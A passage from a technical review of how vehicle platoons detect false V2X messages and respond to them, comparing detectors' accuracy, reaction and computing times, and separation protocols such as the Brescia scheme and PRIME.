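A message classifier labels a particular sender, so its output identifies the suspect. The vehicle can also attach the suspicious messages to a misbehaviour report. An alarm about a vehicle's own motion does not identify a sender. In a Ploeg platoon, the likely source of the false data is the car in front, since the controller uses no other messages, but that car may be honest and reacting to an attack further ahead. In a PATH or Flatbed platoon, the false data could have come from the leader or the car in front.

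Kalogiannis and colleagues looked for the culprit in the weights that AIMformer uses when it reads the whole platoon together. If the leader was the attacker, the largest weights in the last block generally fell on the leader. If the third car was the attacker, the result depended on the controller:

| Controller | Cars with the largest weights | Help in finding the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PATH | the leader and the joining car | none |
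| Ploeg | the fourth car, directly behind the attacker | indirect, because the attacker is the car in front |
| Consensus | the fourth car | indirect |
| Flatbed | mainly the attacker, but also the joining car | direct |

The researchers do not report how often such a method would correctly identify the attacker. A large weight shows that a car's data influenced the calculation, but that car could be the attacker, a victim or a useful reference. The attacker also occupied only two positions in the training data, so the network may have learned to focus on those positions. A fair test would place the attacker in other positions.

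A detector that analyzes the whole platoon together needs the cars to send their sensor data to one place, such as a roadside computer. A compromised car could falsify these data too, but in the simulations every car appears to contribute honest readings. Kalogiannis and colleagues propose that each car run a local detector for fast alarms and query a roadside detector for a more accurate result and the attacker's identity. The roadside result would then depend partly on data from the suspect.

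The detector by Iorio and colleagues avoids some of these problems by comparing a sender's messages directly with radar measurements of the same vehicle. It can detect combined falsification and identify the sender. But it works only for the car in front, and its spacing checks would first need the repair for joins and exits.

### Attacks outside the training data

The nine kinds of false data do not include replay. In a platoon that is driving gently, replayed data may hardly change how the followers move, so a detector that relies on those changes would have little to detect. The published transformer scores pool all nine kinds, so a high overall score could hide a weakness against one of them. The scores also do not show how well AIMformer detects combined falsification.

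Li and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but do not say whether they kept repetitions of the same setting together. Very similar runs may therefore appear in both parts, as with the Brescia network.

Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Kalogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that their system covers known attack patterns and that an attacker might design new ones to evade it. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (Eslami and Pirani, 2025) shows that an attacker can steer a platoon along a path it chooses without being detected under some conditions, which depend on the controller and on which vehicles exchange messages. An attacker could try to evade a detector that judges effects by keeping each car's movements within the range of a normal join or exit. The hidden Markov detector could also be vulnerable to this, because it accepts any second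 of driving that resembles one of its three models, even if nobody has asked to join or leave.

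## Accuracy and reaction time while driving

A detector must raise the alarm while the deceived vehicle still has time to brake. In a platoon with short gaps, a strong attack leaves only a second or two. In simulated driving, both Brescia detectors usually reacted within half a second. The first raised no false alarms but missed about one in six attacks that replayed a single neighbour's data. With suitable software, computation takes a tiny part of the available time, and most of the delay comes from waiting for messages that reveal the attack.

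### How much time a follower has

Suppose a false message makes a follower accelerate towards the car in front. Both cars start at the same speed with a gap g between them. The closing speed grows at a rate a while the deception lasts, and the follower can later reduce it at a rate b by braking. After t seconds, the closing speed is at and the gap has shrunk by ½at². Braking uses up another (at)²/2b, so the follower only just avoids a collision if:

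½at² + (at)²/2b = g

Solving for t gives the longest time the deception can last:

t = √(2g / (a(1 + a/b)))

With a = 4 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², a gap of 15 m allows about 2.1 s. The follower uses 9 m of the gap while it accelerates and the other 6 m while it brakes. The table shows how the time changes with the strength of the attack, again with b = 6 m/s².

| Relative acceleration a | Time with a 15 m gap | Time with a 5 m gap |
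|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 5.1 s | 2.9 s |
| 2 m/s² | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 m/s² | 2.1 s | 1.2 s |

These figures are only illustrative, because they assume constant accelerations and brakes that respond instantly, and they ignore the radar, which makes the controller resist accelerating as the gap shrinks. The time is much shorter if the car in front brakes while reporting that it is speeding up, because a is then larger and b smaller. With a = 8 and b = 2 m/s², the time for a 5 m gap is only 0.5 s. The formula also doesn't cover false messages that make a follower brake. Such braking mainly endangers the cars behind, which at least receive true messages from the braking car.

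The available time has to cover waiting for messages that reveal the attack, computing a label, warning other vehicles and applying the brakes. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) similarly divides a driver's response to a braking car into the time to generate a message, the time to transmit it and the driver's reaction time. According to the paper, on-board sensors typically deliver results 10 to 50 times a second, so a check against the radar need not add more than about 0.1 s.

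Assuming a warning takes 0.1 s and the brakes need 0.3 s to take effect, the first two steps can take about 0.8 s with a 5 m gap and 1.7 s with a 15 m gap.

### Fixed and sliding windows

The first Brescia network uses non-overlapping windows of five messages, so in a platoon it produces a result every 0.5 s. The second uses a sliding window of the same length and produces a result after every message, or every 0.1 s.

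The reaction time also depends on how many false messages a window must contain before the network detects the attack. The table gives the resulting delays, excluding computing time, for an attack that begins at a random moment. As in the Brescia simulations, the delays are measured from the start of the misbehaviour. The first false message can follow up to 0.1 s later.

| False messages needed | Fixed window, average | Fixed window, longest | Sliding window, average | Sliding window, longest |
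|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 0.05 s | 0.1 s |
| 2 | 0.35 s | 0.6 s | 0.15 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 0.45 s | 0.7 s | 0.25 s | 0.3 s |
| 5 | 0.65 s | 0.9 s | 0.45 s | 0.5 s |

A sliding window saves 0.2 s on average in every row, but it requires five times as many classifications, which means more computing and more opportunities for false alarms.

### Results from the Brescia simulations

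Few researchers have tested detectors inside a simulated platoon that reacts to the alarms. Gaber and colleagues point out that F2MD, a well-known framework for running detectors during traffic simulations, evaluates detection and reporting but not how the vehicles move. Franceschini and colleagues connected their network to the simulated vehicles so that each vehicle classified messages as it received them. They repeated the 9,600 platoon runs described earlier, this time with the detector switched on.

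The detector never flagged a genuine message as false. Each run contained an average of 22.5 s of driving before the misbehaviour began, or about 60 hours in total across all runs. At the network's offline false alarm rate, a follower would have received about 4,800 false alarms about its predecessor in that time.

Given a result of zero in 60 hours, the true rate is probably below 3 in 60 hours, or one every 20 hours, by a common statistical rule. This limit applies only to the same kind of driving, in which the leader repeats a gentle ten-second cycle of speeding up and slowing down.

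The detector missed 1.97% of the misbehaviour, and every miss was a replay from one neighbour. Such replays made up an eighth of the runs, so the detector missed about 16% of them. Franceschini and colleagues similarly report that the detector missed the attack or reacted too slowly in about 15% of replay runs.

The misses also show that the offline score is a poor guide to how well the network detects replay in a platoon. Offline, the network classified 6% of replay windows as genuine. If each window had an independent 6% chance of being missed, the chance of missing five in a row would be less than one in a million. Yet in the missed runs, the network classified every window as genuine until the simulation ended or the cars crashed. This is probably because platoon members drive almost identically, so a steady copy of one member's data looks like genuine driving in every window.

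### How quickly the two detectors reacted

The first detector typically reacted in about 0.25 s, which is the average wait for the end of a fixed window. Some reactions took longer, so the network sometimes missed an attack in the first window that contained false messages. In three replay runs, detection took 3.9, 4.0 and 4.4 s. All three times exceed the 2.1 s in the example with a 15 m gap, although replayed data from a gently driving platoon would probably cause weaker acceleration and leave more time.

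The combined detector of Ghiro and colleagues, which adds plausibility rules to a smaller network, reacted in about 0.1 s on average. It usually raised the alarm at the first false message, but it often needed two messages for constant positions and mostly needed a full window of five for both kinds of replay. Surrounding traffic made little difference.

If every run had followed this pattern, the average over the eight kinds would be about 0.16 s, reasonably close to the published value. These averages include only the attacks that each detector detected, so missed attacks do not raise a detector's average.

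Ghiro and colleagues suggest that the first frozen position passes because it is still within the rules' bounds. It may also be correct or nearly correct. A vehicle that freezes its position when the fault begins has moved at most 2.8 m by the next message, and if it freezes the position in that message instead, the first frozen position is correct.

The two papers' figures differ on how much faster the second detector is. Ghiro and colleagues write that the average reaction time fell from 0.5 s to about 0.1 s, but Franceschini and colleagues had reported an average close to 0.25 s for the first detector. Ghiro and colleagues may have quoted the time between verdicts, which is 0.5 s. The three slow replay runs cannot explain the difference, because they add only about 0.001 s to the average over more than 9,000 detected attacks.

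If 0.25 s is correct, the improvement is about 0.15 s, and the change to sliding windows could account for all of it. Testing the first network with a sliding window would show whether the rules and the new network also help.

Ghiro and colleagues report that the combined detector detected 98.56% of replays from one neighbour and 98.33% of replays from random neighbours when the misbehaving vehicle was outside the platoon. They do not give the corresponding rates for platoon members, or a false alarm rate for simulated driving. It is therefore unclear how much the combined detector improves on the first detector's 16% miss rate, since a platoon member can copy vehicles that drive almost exactly as it does.

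### From city traffic to a motorway

Both networks were trained on city traffic with one message a second, then tested in simulations of a motorway with ten messages a second. A window of five messages therefore covers four seconds in the training data but only 0.4 s in a platoon. Subtracting the first message removes the map coordinates but not this difference in time scale.

The higher speed and the shorter interval partly cancel out, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The table compares the position differences the network receives from two cars driving at a steady speed.

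| Message in the window | City car at 10 km/h, one message a second | Platoon car at 100 km/h, ten messages a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.8 m after 1 s | 2.8 m after 0.1 s |
| 3rd | 5.6 m after 2 s | 5.6 m after 0.2 s |
| 4th | 8.3 m after 3 s | 8.3 m after 0.3 s |
| 5th | 11.1 m after 4 s | 11.1 m after 0.4 s |

Apart from the time column, the platoon car's data resemble those of a city car in very slow traffic. The times are shorter than any in the training data, so the network has to extrapolate.

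Speeds also change very little within a 0.4 s window. The leader in the simulations never accelerates at more than about 0.9 m/s², so its speed changes by less than 0.4 m/s in that time. A city car that brakes at 3 m/s² changes its speed by 12 m/s over a four-second training window. The smaller speed changes on the motorway may explain why the first detector raised no false alarms there but many on city data.

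Emergency braking would be a harder test. If a car suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², its reported acceleration changes by that much between two messages, and a detector might mistake the change for an attack. A false alarm would be most dangerous in such situations, but the Brescia runs contain no emergency braking. They show only that the networks can handle a new road and a new message rate in gentle driving.

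The message rate on a real road may also vary. Ghiro and colleagues point out that vehicles in VeReMi send messages at a fixed rate, whereas the European standard sets conditions for when a vehicle should send one. If messages arrive less often or get lost, a window takes longer to fill. When the five messages are too far apart in time, the network produces no result and the combined design uses only the rules. Ghiro and colleagues turned this time limit off for the VeReMi tests.

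### Windows that are only partly false

The training data included no windows in which messages change from true to false partway through, which can happen when an attack begins during driving. Franceschini and colleagues suggest that this may have delayed some of their detector's reactions.

For example, suppose a car driving at a steady 28 m/s starts sending random speeds with the last message of a window. The table compares the speed differences that the network would receive from this window with those from a window in which all five speeds are random.

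| Window | 2nd message | 3rd message | 4th message | 5th message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five speeds random | −12 m/s | +9 m/s | −20 m/s | +3 m/s |
| Only the last speed random | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | −15 m/s |

The second row contains an impossible drop in speed but does not look like the random-speed examples in the training data. A network may still recognise it, and the combined detector's results suggest that its network often classifies such windows correctly. The rules alone could not have overruled a confident network here, because a false speed breaks only one rule at first.

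Replay seems to be an exception. When a platoon member switches from reporting its own position to reporting that of the car behind, its reported position jumps back by about 20 m at 100 km/h. This breaks the position rule by a wide margin, yet the combined detector usually needed five false messages to raise the alarm. The network probably still labelled the window genuine with high confidence, which overrode the rules. After the jump, the messages copied from the same car were consistent with one another. The detector could avoid this delay if an impossible jump were enough to trigger the alarm.

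Researchers could also add windows to the training data that start with a few messages from VeReMi's ground truth files and continue with messages from the false data. Labelling each window by its last message, as the Brescia group does, would then train the network to react to the start of an attack.

### Computing times on real hardware

The reaction times from the Brescia simulations almost certainly exclude computing time, because the clock in this kind of simulation stops while a program calculates. Neither paper gives a computing time in milliseconds.

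In the runs with surrounding traffic, a vehicle could receive ten messages a second from each of 12 others. The combined detector runs its network ten times for every message, which makes 1,200 network calculations a second. If they run one after another, each must take less than 0.83 ms for the detector to keep up. A network with 39,000 parameters should manage this on suitable hardware, but nobody has published a measurement. The vehicle could also classify messages from its own platoon first.

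The Stockholm group measured computing times for two of its detectors. Kalogiannis and colleagues ran the hidden Markov detector on a 1.66 GHz Intel Atom processor, chosen to represent a modest on-board computer. The most accurate version took 130 ms to classify the data and the slowest took 280 ms. They consider this acceptable because the detector examines one second of driving.

However, new measurements arrive every 100 ms. A detector that took 130 ms to process each one would be three seconds behind after ten seconds of driving. On this processor, it would have to skip some measurements or divide the work between processor cores. The two faster workstation processors in the same test needed much less time.

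Kalogiannis and colleagues measured the computing time of the transformer AIMformer on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board with a graphics processor. They converted the network with three software packages and averaged the time over 1,000 runs. The table compares the smaller model for a single car's position in the platoon with the general model for all positions.

| Software | Model for one position | General model |
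|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite, with 8-bit numbers | 0.13 ms | 0.26 ms |
| TensorRT | about 0.4 ms | 0.75–0.8 ms |
| ONNX, on the graphics processor | about 10 ms | slower |
| ONNX, on the main processor only | 50 ms or more | up to about 600 ms |

For the same network on the same board, the choice of software changes the computing time by a factor of several hundred or more, and the slowest option could not keep up with ten messages a second. Rounding the network's parameters to 8-bit numbers made it smaller and faster with almost no loss of accuracy. These times are averages, and designers of a safety system also need to know the longest delay, for instance when the computer is busy checking signatures.

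The speed comparison with AttentionGuard, the group's earlier transformer, is misleading. Kalogiannis and colleagues list AttentionGuard's computing time as 100–500 ms and describe AIMformer as 100 to 1,000 times faster. But in the original paper, Li and colleagues use 100 and 500 ms for the time between verdicts, during which the detector collects one or five new measurements, respectively. They did not measure computing time, and they ran the network on a powerful desktop computer. AttentionGuard might be as fast as AIMformer on the same board.

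### A fast network still has to wait

Cutting AIMformer's computing time from 0.8 to 0.13 ms makes no practical difference to a follower with 1.2 s to spare, because the network gets new data only every 100 ms and examines a full second of driving. Detection speed depends more on how soon after an attack begins the data differ clearly from normal driving.

AIMformer's published scores do not measure how quickly it detects an attack, because a missed time step at the start of an attack counts the same as one near the end. With the PATH controller, the detector caught 81% of the attack steps when it processed each car's data separately. In a ten-second attack, the first alarm would come 1.9 s late if the detector missed only the first 19% of the steps, but it could come almost immediately if the misses were scattered. The labels also mark an attack only once it has changed a car's motion, so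 the scores leave out the time between the false message and its effect. Reporting a reaction time for each attack would be more useful.

A longer interval between decisions hardly improved AttentionGuard's general model, but it improved some of the models for single positions. When the interval increased from 0.1 s to 1 s, the weighted F1 score of the model for the second car rose from 0.90 to 0.95, while the score of the model for the joining car stayed at 0.92. Li and colleagues warn that a 1 s interval could be catastrophic in a platoon and prefer a faster, less precise decision if the vehicle has a suitable response.

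Gradual attacks take longer to detect because the evidence accumulates slowly. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) studied a related problem, in which an attacker transmits fake satellite signals to gradually shift a receiver's calculated position. Even excluding computing time, several detectors, including one based on a Kalman filter, needed roughly 5 to 12 s to detect the attack at false positive rates of 5 to 15%, because the error first had to grow beyond the detection threshold.

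A gradual attack also takes longer to become dangerous. If a false acceleration grows by 0.5 m/s² every second, as in the Stockholm simulations, and the follower copies it fully, the closing speed after t seconds is 0.25t² m/s and the gap has shrunk by t³/12 m. With a 5 m gap and the same relative braking of 6 m/s², the follower must start braking within about 3.7 s to avoid a collision, compared with 1.2 s in the earlier example. This extra time helps only if the system detects the drift while it is still small.

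The Kalman filter detector of Iorio and colleagues, described earlier, took 1.75 to 3.9 s on average to detect drifting values. In a PATH platoon with 5 m gaps, Kalogiannis and colleagues found that detection came soon enough to prevent a crash from a gradual false acceleration, but too late when an accomplice also jammed the radio. They attribute this to the detector's "processing delay", but at least a second of that delay is a deliberate wait to confirm the failed comparison, which a faster processor would not shorten.

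Such a confirmation period reduces false alarms. In the worst case consistent with its offline result, the combined detector would raise one false alarm every 200 s for each sender. If the errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would lengthen this interval to about 110 hours and delay detection by only 0.1 s. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring sliding windows share four of their five messages and often produce the same error.

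The age of evidence can matter as much as computing speed. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) tested a system at an intersection that checks whether a vehicle's software is unmodified before trusting the vehicle. Slowing the system's response fivefold ruled out 19 operating conditions in which it had met its deadline, while renewing the software check every ten seconds instead of every two ruled out 22. These numbers apply only to the equipment tested, but the same approach suits a platoon, where message age and computing time count towards the same deadline.

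The table brings together the delays for the five detectors.

| Detector | Waiting for evidence | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| First Brescia network | typically 0.25 s, up to 4.4 s for replay | not published |
| Combined Brescia detector | about 0.1 s on average, up to 0.5 s for replay | not published |
| Hidden Markov models | not published, uses 1 s of driving | 130–280 ms on a modest processor |
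| AttentionGuard | not published, uses 1 s of driving | not published |
| AIMformer | not published, uses 1 s of driving | 0.13–0.8 ms with suitable software |

None of these studies measured both delays for the same detector. The combined Brescia detector has the best published reaction times. Even its slowest detections would fit within the 0.8 s available in the example with a 5 m gap, if its computing takes less than 0.3 s. This comparison covers only the attacks it detected, and none of the eight kinds of attack in its test was a gradual drift.

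## From a label to a safe separation of the vehicles

An alarm prevents a crash only if the vehicle responds in time. The Brescia group connected both its detectors to a protocol that breaks up the platoon and leaves each vehicle driving on its own sensors. In the group's simulations, this cut the share of runs with a crash to about 2%, and the remaining crashes came from replay attacks. The switch to radar probably provides the early protection, because it takes effect almost at once, while widening the gaps takes more than 20 s. The protocol's main weakness is that a single false alarm or false warning can break up the whole platoon.

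### The Brescia protocol

In the design by Franceschini and colleagues, any label other than "genuine" starts the same sequence:

1. The vehicle that raised the alarm broadcasts a warning, and the vehicles that receive it repeat it.
2. The followers use their radar instead of the messages.
3. Each follower gradually widens its gap. This phase is called gap control.
4. When the gap is large enough for ACC, the follower switches to ACC.

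Ghiro and colleagues use the same sequence but start it only if the misbehaving vehicle belongs to the platoon. A car in the next lane may also send false data, but the platoon's controllers do not use its messages.

Both papers illustrate the protocol with four cars averaging 100 km/h. The leader's reported position freezes 40 s into the run, when the gaps are about 15 m. The gaps grow to about 35 m by 63 s, when the followers switch to ACC, so the separation takes 23 s.

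The two distances follow from the controllers' settings, which combine a headway with a fixed 2 m:

Ploeg gap = 0.5 s × 27.8 m/s + 2 m = 15.9 m

ACC gap = 1.2 s × 27.8 m/s + 2 m = 35.3 m

With the more cautious ACC headway of 2 s from the Stockholm simulations, the separation would take roughly twice as long at the same rate.

### How gap control works

The Brescia group took the gap control algorithm from earlier work on radio failures by Segata, Lo Cigno and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Technology Cooperative Driving*. If a controller's target gap suddenly doubled, the vehicle would brake sharply. The algorithm therefore raises the target in small steps. For a controller that uses a headway, the headway must grow each second by:

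Δh = Δg / v

Here Δg is how fast the gap should grow, in metres per second, and v is the vehicle's speed. At 27.8 m/s, widening the gap by 1 m/s means adding 0.036 s to the headway every second. Increasing the headway from 0.5 to 1.2 s would then take 19.4 s. In the published example, the vehicle takes a little longer than this to reach the final target, which is consistent with a rate of about this size. The algorithm waits until the measured distance matches the target before it changes controllers.

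All the followers widen their gaps at the same time, so each has to drive slower than the vehicle ahead of it. In the four-car example, the first follower drives on average 0.8 m/s slower than the leader, and the last one 2.5 m/s slower. In a platoon of 16, the last vehicle would have to fall back about 290 m. To do so in 23 s, it would need to average about 54 km/h while the leader drove at 100 km/h, which would be dangerous on a busy motorway.

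Segata and colleagues noticed the same effect in platoons of eight. Vehicles braked harder towards the back, and they warn that this could be unsafe in a long platoon. They suggest that the vehicles could coordinate the widening of the gaps over the radio links that still work. Opening the gaps one after another would keep the slowdown small, but opening 15 gaps at 1 m/s would take nearly five minutes. Franceschini and colleagues simulated platoons of 16, but their published example of a separation has only four cars.

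### Which step prevents the crash

The steps take effect at very different times. The table uses the example with the frozen position.

| Step | When it takes effect | What changes for the car behind the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Label | typically 0.1–0.25 s after the misbehaviour begins | nothing yet |
| Warning | shortly after the label | nothing, but cars further back can prepare |
| Radar | almost at once | the false position no longer affects its distance |
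| Gap control | over the next 23 s | it gains less than 1 m in the first second |
| ACC | after about 23 s | it no longer needs messages |

At 100 km/h, the distance that a Brescia follower calculates from a frozen position falls to zero in about half a second. Gap control adds less than half a metre in that time, which is too little to prevent the crash. Switching to radar can prevent it by replacing the false distance with a measured one. Gap control then lets the follower drive safely without messages for longer.

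The switch would help less against a false acceleration. The Ploeg controller requires the acceleration of the car in front, which radar does not measure. Neither Brescia paper explains what replaces the transmitted value while the gaps widen. If the follower keeps using the transmitted value, the attack continues during gap control. If the follower estimates the acceleration from changes in radar speed, the estimate arrives late. According to Segata and colleagues, an earlier design of this kind damped disturbances better than ACC but still amplified them slightly at short headways. The Brescia runs test neither option, because none of their eight kinds of misbehaviour falsifies only the acceleration.

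### Collisions with the defence switched on

Franceschini and colleagues ran 19,200 simulations, half of them with the detector and protocol switched on. They report that the defence reduced the overall crash rate from 58% to 2%. The starting figure should probably be about 46%, as calculated earlier from the separate rates, but the reduction is large either way.

The remaining crashes all came from replay of one neighbour's data. The detector missed about 15% of these attacks or reacted too slowly. This kind of replay makes up an eighth of the runs, so late or missed detections occurred in about 1.9% of all runs. The reported 2% crash rate fits only if nearly all of them ended in a crash. Without a defence, 63% of replay runs crash, which would give an overall rate of about 1.2%. Either the missed replays were more dangerous than average, or the 2% is the rate of missed attacks rather than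 crashes.

In the simulations by Ghiro and colleagues, the defence cut the crash rate for constant position, random position and eventual stop attacks from 100% to 0%. The result was the same with and without nine other vehicles around the platoon. Some replay runs still ended in a crash, though far fewer than without the defence. Each experiment had 100 runs, so zero crashes is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%.

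The large reductions are partly due to the vulnerable baseline, since a platoon that always used radar for distance might avoid most of these crashes without a detector. A comparison between such a platoon and the full Brescia system is missing. If their crash rates were similar, the detector would be useful mainly against other attacks, such as false accelerations.

The protocol also dissolves the platoon for random speeds and the other kinds of misbehaviour that never caused a crash, even without a defence. Because the detector identifies the kind of misbehaviour, a vehicle could instead respond to a false speed by using the speed measured by its radar and keeping its place in the platoon. However, mislabelling would then be more serious, because it could lead to the wrong response.

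### What a false alarm costs

The first Brescia network's offline error rate of 1.1% would mean a false alarm about every 45 s for each sender. In the protocol, one alarm from any follower dissolves the platoon. A platoon of eight has seven followers watching their predecessors, so it would have a false alarm about every 6 s and could not stay together.

The simulations produced no false alarms, but as calculated earlier, this result is compatible with one every 20 hours. At that rate, trucks that drive eight hours a day would lose their platoon every two or three days. A test would need about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to support a claim of fewer than one per 1,000 hours.

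The kind of driving matters more than the number of hours. The simulations left out many likely causes of false alarms on a real motorway, such as sudden braking, noisy position data, cars that cut in, and tunnels without satellite reception.

If the road is clear, a false alarm mainly wastes fuel and road space. A platoon of eight becomes about 136 m longer, and the Brescia protocol has no step for closing the gaps again. In the fallback design of Segata and colleagues, vehicles can return to a shorter gap after a radio link has worked reliably for 10 s, unless all the links have failed. A detector could use a similar waiting period after an isolated alarm, but an attacker could then stop sending false messages for 10 s and resume afterwards.

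A false alarm during emergency braking could cause a crash. The followers would stop using true accelerations just when they needed them most.

Segata and colleagues also describe a way to limit the disruption when a vehicle has to give up a controller that depends on the leader. The vehicle announces itself as a temporary leader, and the vehicles behind follow it instead. A platoon could respond to an alarm similarly, by splitting behind the suspect. Only one gap would have to grow, and both parts of the platoon could continue. The announcement would need protection, because a compromised member could use it to take control of every vehicle behind it.

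### False warnings

A compromised member can also deliberately cause a false alarm. In the Brescia protocol, a vehicle that receives a warning starts to separate without checking the accusation. One signed message could therefore dissolve the platoon, and the attacker could do the same to the next platoon it joined. Neither paper describes a defence against this, or a limit on how often vehicles repeat a warning.

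The signature on a warning identifies its sender, which helps an authority afterwards but does not keep the platoon together. A better defence would be to include the suspicious messages in the warning. They carry the accused vehicle's signature, so the accuser cannot invent them, and every receiver could run the same classifier on them. The receivers could switch to radar, which has little downside, and wait for the classifier's result before widening their gaps. Nobody has tested such a scheme in a platoon.

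Even this would not stop an attacker that triggers the alarm on purpose. A member that wants to break up the platoon can report a position several kilometres away. The alarm would then be correct, and the protocol would break up the platoon as the attacker intended. The platoon can avoid this only by removing the attacker and continuing without it.

### Switching to ACC at once

The simplest response to an alarm is to ignore all messages and switch to ACC immediately. Segata and colleagues tested this after radio failures, with eight cars under the PATH controller at 100 km/h and gaps of 5 m. When nothing else happened, the cars slowed down and reached their new gaps safely. But cars collided when a vehicle in front of the platoon braked at 7 m/s² to 30 km/h soon after the failure. This happened whether one car or all of them had switched to ACC.

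The usual ACC formula helps explain why:

braking = (closing speed + 0.1 × missing distance) / headway

A car 5 m behind the car in front is about 30 m short of its ACC gap, so it brakes at (0.1 × 30) / 1.2 = 2.5 m/s². To brake at 7 m/s², it must be closing at more than 5 m/s. By this estimate, the 5 m gap closes in about 2 s, while the car in front brakes for 2.8 s. A more aggressive ACC would brake earlier but also react more sharply every time a platoon broke up.

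With gradual gap control, the cars avoided the collision, although those at the back had to brake at about 8 m/s². This result does not apply directly to a compromised member. Segata and colleagues gave each vehicle three independent radio links, so when one failed, true messages kept arriving over the other two while the gaps widened. They note that if all three failed almost at once, the result would be the same as switching straight to ACC. A compromised member's false data reach the follower over every link, so a backup radio does not help. The Brescia group did not test an alarm followed by emergency braking.

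### Correcting the false values

A vehicle could instead replace a suspicious value with an estimate and stay in the platoon. *REPLACE* (2021) uses machine learning for this. It adds detection and correction to the platoon controller to protect a follower from false reports of the preceding vehicle's position, and its design accounts for the limited computing power in cars.

A prediction soon becomes outdated. If a follower assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed, but that car brakes at 6 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 3 m after one second and 12 m after two, which is most of a 16 m gap. A correction can therefore cover a short interruption, but after that the follower needs a measurement. The radar provides one for position but cannot measure acceleration directly. An estimate would therefore be more valuable for acceleration, but *REPLACE* addresses false positions.

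A platoon can also ask for outside confirmation. *Mitigating Position Falsification Attacks* combines several ways of reacting with Vouch, a system that provides proof of a vehicle's location. The time needed to react depended heavily on how subtle the attack was, but the reactions were fast enough for all the attacks tested. Errors in the location proofs also affect whether a platoon can react in time, so the system must measure position accurately enough for the short gaps between vehicles.

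### Removing the culprit and keeping the platoon

In *Collaborative Vehicle Platoons With Guaranteed Safety Against Cyber-Attacks*, Keijzer, Chanfreut and colleagues (2025) keep the platoon together by disabling only the radio links under attack, and the controller then works with the remaining links. However, the compromised vehicle keeps its place in the platoon, and the vehicles behind it still have to react to its movements.

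PRIME moves the vehicle as well. It is a protocol from KTH that gives four vehicles a role: the leader, the accused, the accuser directly behind it, and a verifier directly in front of it. It works as follows:

1. The accuser reports the accused to the leader.
2. The leader orders the accused to move into the next lane, and the verifier checks with a rear-facing sensor that it has left.
3. The accuser has to leave too, and the verifier checks this in the same way.
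4. The accuser slows down and rejoins at the back of the platoon.
5. Only then may the accused rejoin, behind the accuser.

At the back of the platoon, the accused vehicle has no followers to mislead until another vehicle joins behind it. The accuser also loses its place, which discourages false accusations. Honest accusers lose their places too, but a false alarm disturbs two vehicles instead of the whole platoon.

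Kalogiannis and colleagues tested PRIME in simulated platoons of seven cars with the PATH, Ploeg, Consensus and Flatbed controllers. The accuser rejoined the platoon in under 40 s at every speed tested, and the accused took longer. The remaining cars returned to their normal gaps even though the attack continued. In a comparison run that only widened the gap behind the attacker, it stayed wide for as long as the attack lasted.

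#### How PRIME can fail

PRIME requires the detector to identify the compromised vehicle correctly. If the detector flags the wrong car, PRIME removes an uncompromised vehicle and leaves the attacker in the platoon. PRIME also requires a free lane and enough space in traffic, and false data can cause crashes while a vehicle is exiting.

The protocol exchanges eleven signed messages, and an accomplice could jam the radio while this is happening. The PRIME paper includes such an accomplice in its list of threats but does not report simulations of this case. It does discuss several other ways to abuse the protocol:

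- **Repeated accusations.** A vehicle can keep accusing the car in front. It never moves forward by doing so, but two vehicles at the back can disturb the platoon by accusing each other in turn. The leader would have to remember past accusations and refuse unreliable ones.
- **Refusal to leave.** The accused can ignore the order. This strengthens the case against it, but it remains in the platoon, and the car behind would have to widen its gap. Driving around the attacker is a topic for future work.
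- **A compromised leader.** The leader can ignore accusations. The others would then have to dissolve the platoon or choose a new leader. Promoting the next car automatically would be risky, because it might be an accomplice.
- **A change of certificate.** After leaving, the accused can switch to a new certificate and ask to join as a different vehicle, perhaps further forward. The platoon could track it with a laser scanner or by its radio signal.

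Two accomplices gain little by working together. If one of them is involved in an accusation further ahead, the accuser and the accused both leave their places. The other accomplice then moves up two places, but the first ends up at the back.

### When detection comes too late

Both removal and separation depend on an early alarm. In simulated PATH platoons without a defence, all the gradual attacks and a constant false speed led to a crash. Kalogiannis and colleagues found that PRIME prevented these crashes if it started within 750 ms. When it started later, the cars still collided, but less severely.

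No published result shows a detector meeting this limit for drifting values. The Brescia detectors are usually fast enough but were not tested on drift, and the Kalman filter of Iorio and colleagues took at least 1.75 s on average to detect it. In 2022 simulations by Kalogiannis and colleagues, a correct alarm came too late to prevent a crash when a second attacker jammed the radio.

A vehicle could act on weaker evidence by widening its gap as its suspicion grows. Kalogiannis and colleagues discuss this approach in the PRIME paper and say the threshold is hard to choose. If it is too strict, the platoon dissolves quickly, and if it is too loose, the cars can collide before they return to ACC. An attacker can also stay just below the threshold and keep the gaps wide. In some simulations, they combined the approach with PRIME so that the follower could gain space while the protocol removed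 the suspect.

### Reporting and revocation

After the vehicles separate, the compromised vehicle can still join another platoon. The European and American systems therefore have a way to report it and withdraw its certificates.

In Europe, a vehicle sends the ETSI report described earlier to a misbehaviour authority. The authority must decide whether the evidence is sufficient, since a report may be false or result from a faulty sensor. If it decides against the reported vehicle, the certificate authorities stop issuing new certificates to that vehicle. Certificates the vehicle already holds normally remain valid until they expire. European policy lets vehicles store certificates for up to about three months ahead, so a compromised vehicle could keep sending correctly signed messages for weeks.

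The American design, called the Security Credential Management System, also has a central misbehaviour authority. It publishes a list from which vehicles can recognise all the current and future certificates of a revoked vehicle. Vehicles can then reject the revoked vehicle's messages before its certificates expire, but only if they have downloaded the new list.

Neither system can prevent a crash that is seconds away, although revocation protects the next platoon. A vehicle may have no connection to the authority when it raises the alarm, and the authority may wait for several reports before it acts. Even with instant revocation, the follower would only know to ignore the messages. The compromised vehicle would still be driving 5 or 15 m ahead, so the follower would still need radar and a larger gap.

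### Trials on real vehicles

Road trials of platoons have mainly tested fuel use, comfort and control among uncompromised vehicles. No published trial appears to have tested the full sequence, from false message to classifier alarm to separation, on full-size vehicles. The Brescia protocol and PRIME exist only in simulation. The Stockholm group measured computing times on a small computer board, not in a moving vehicle.

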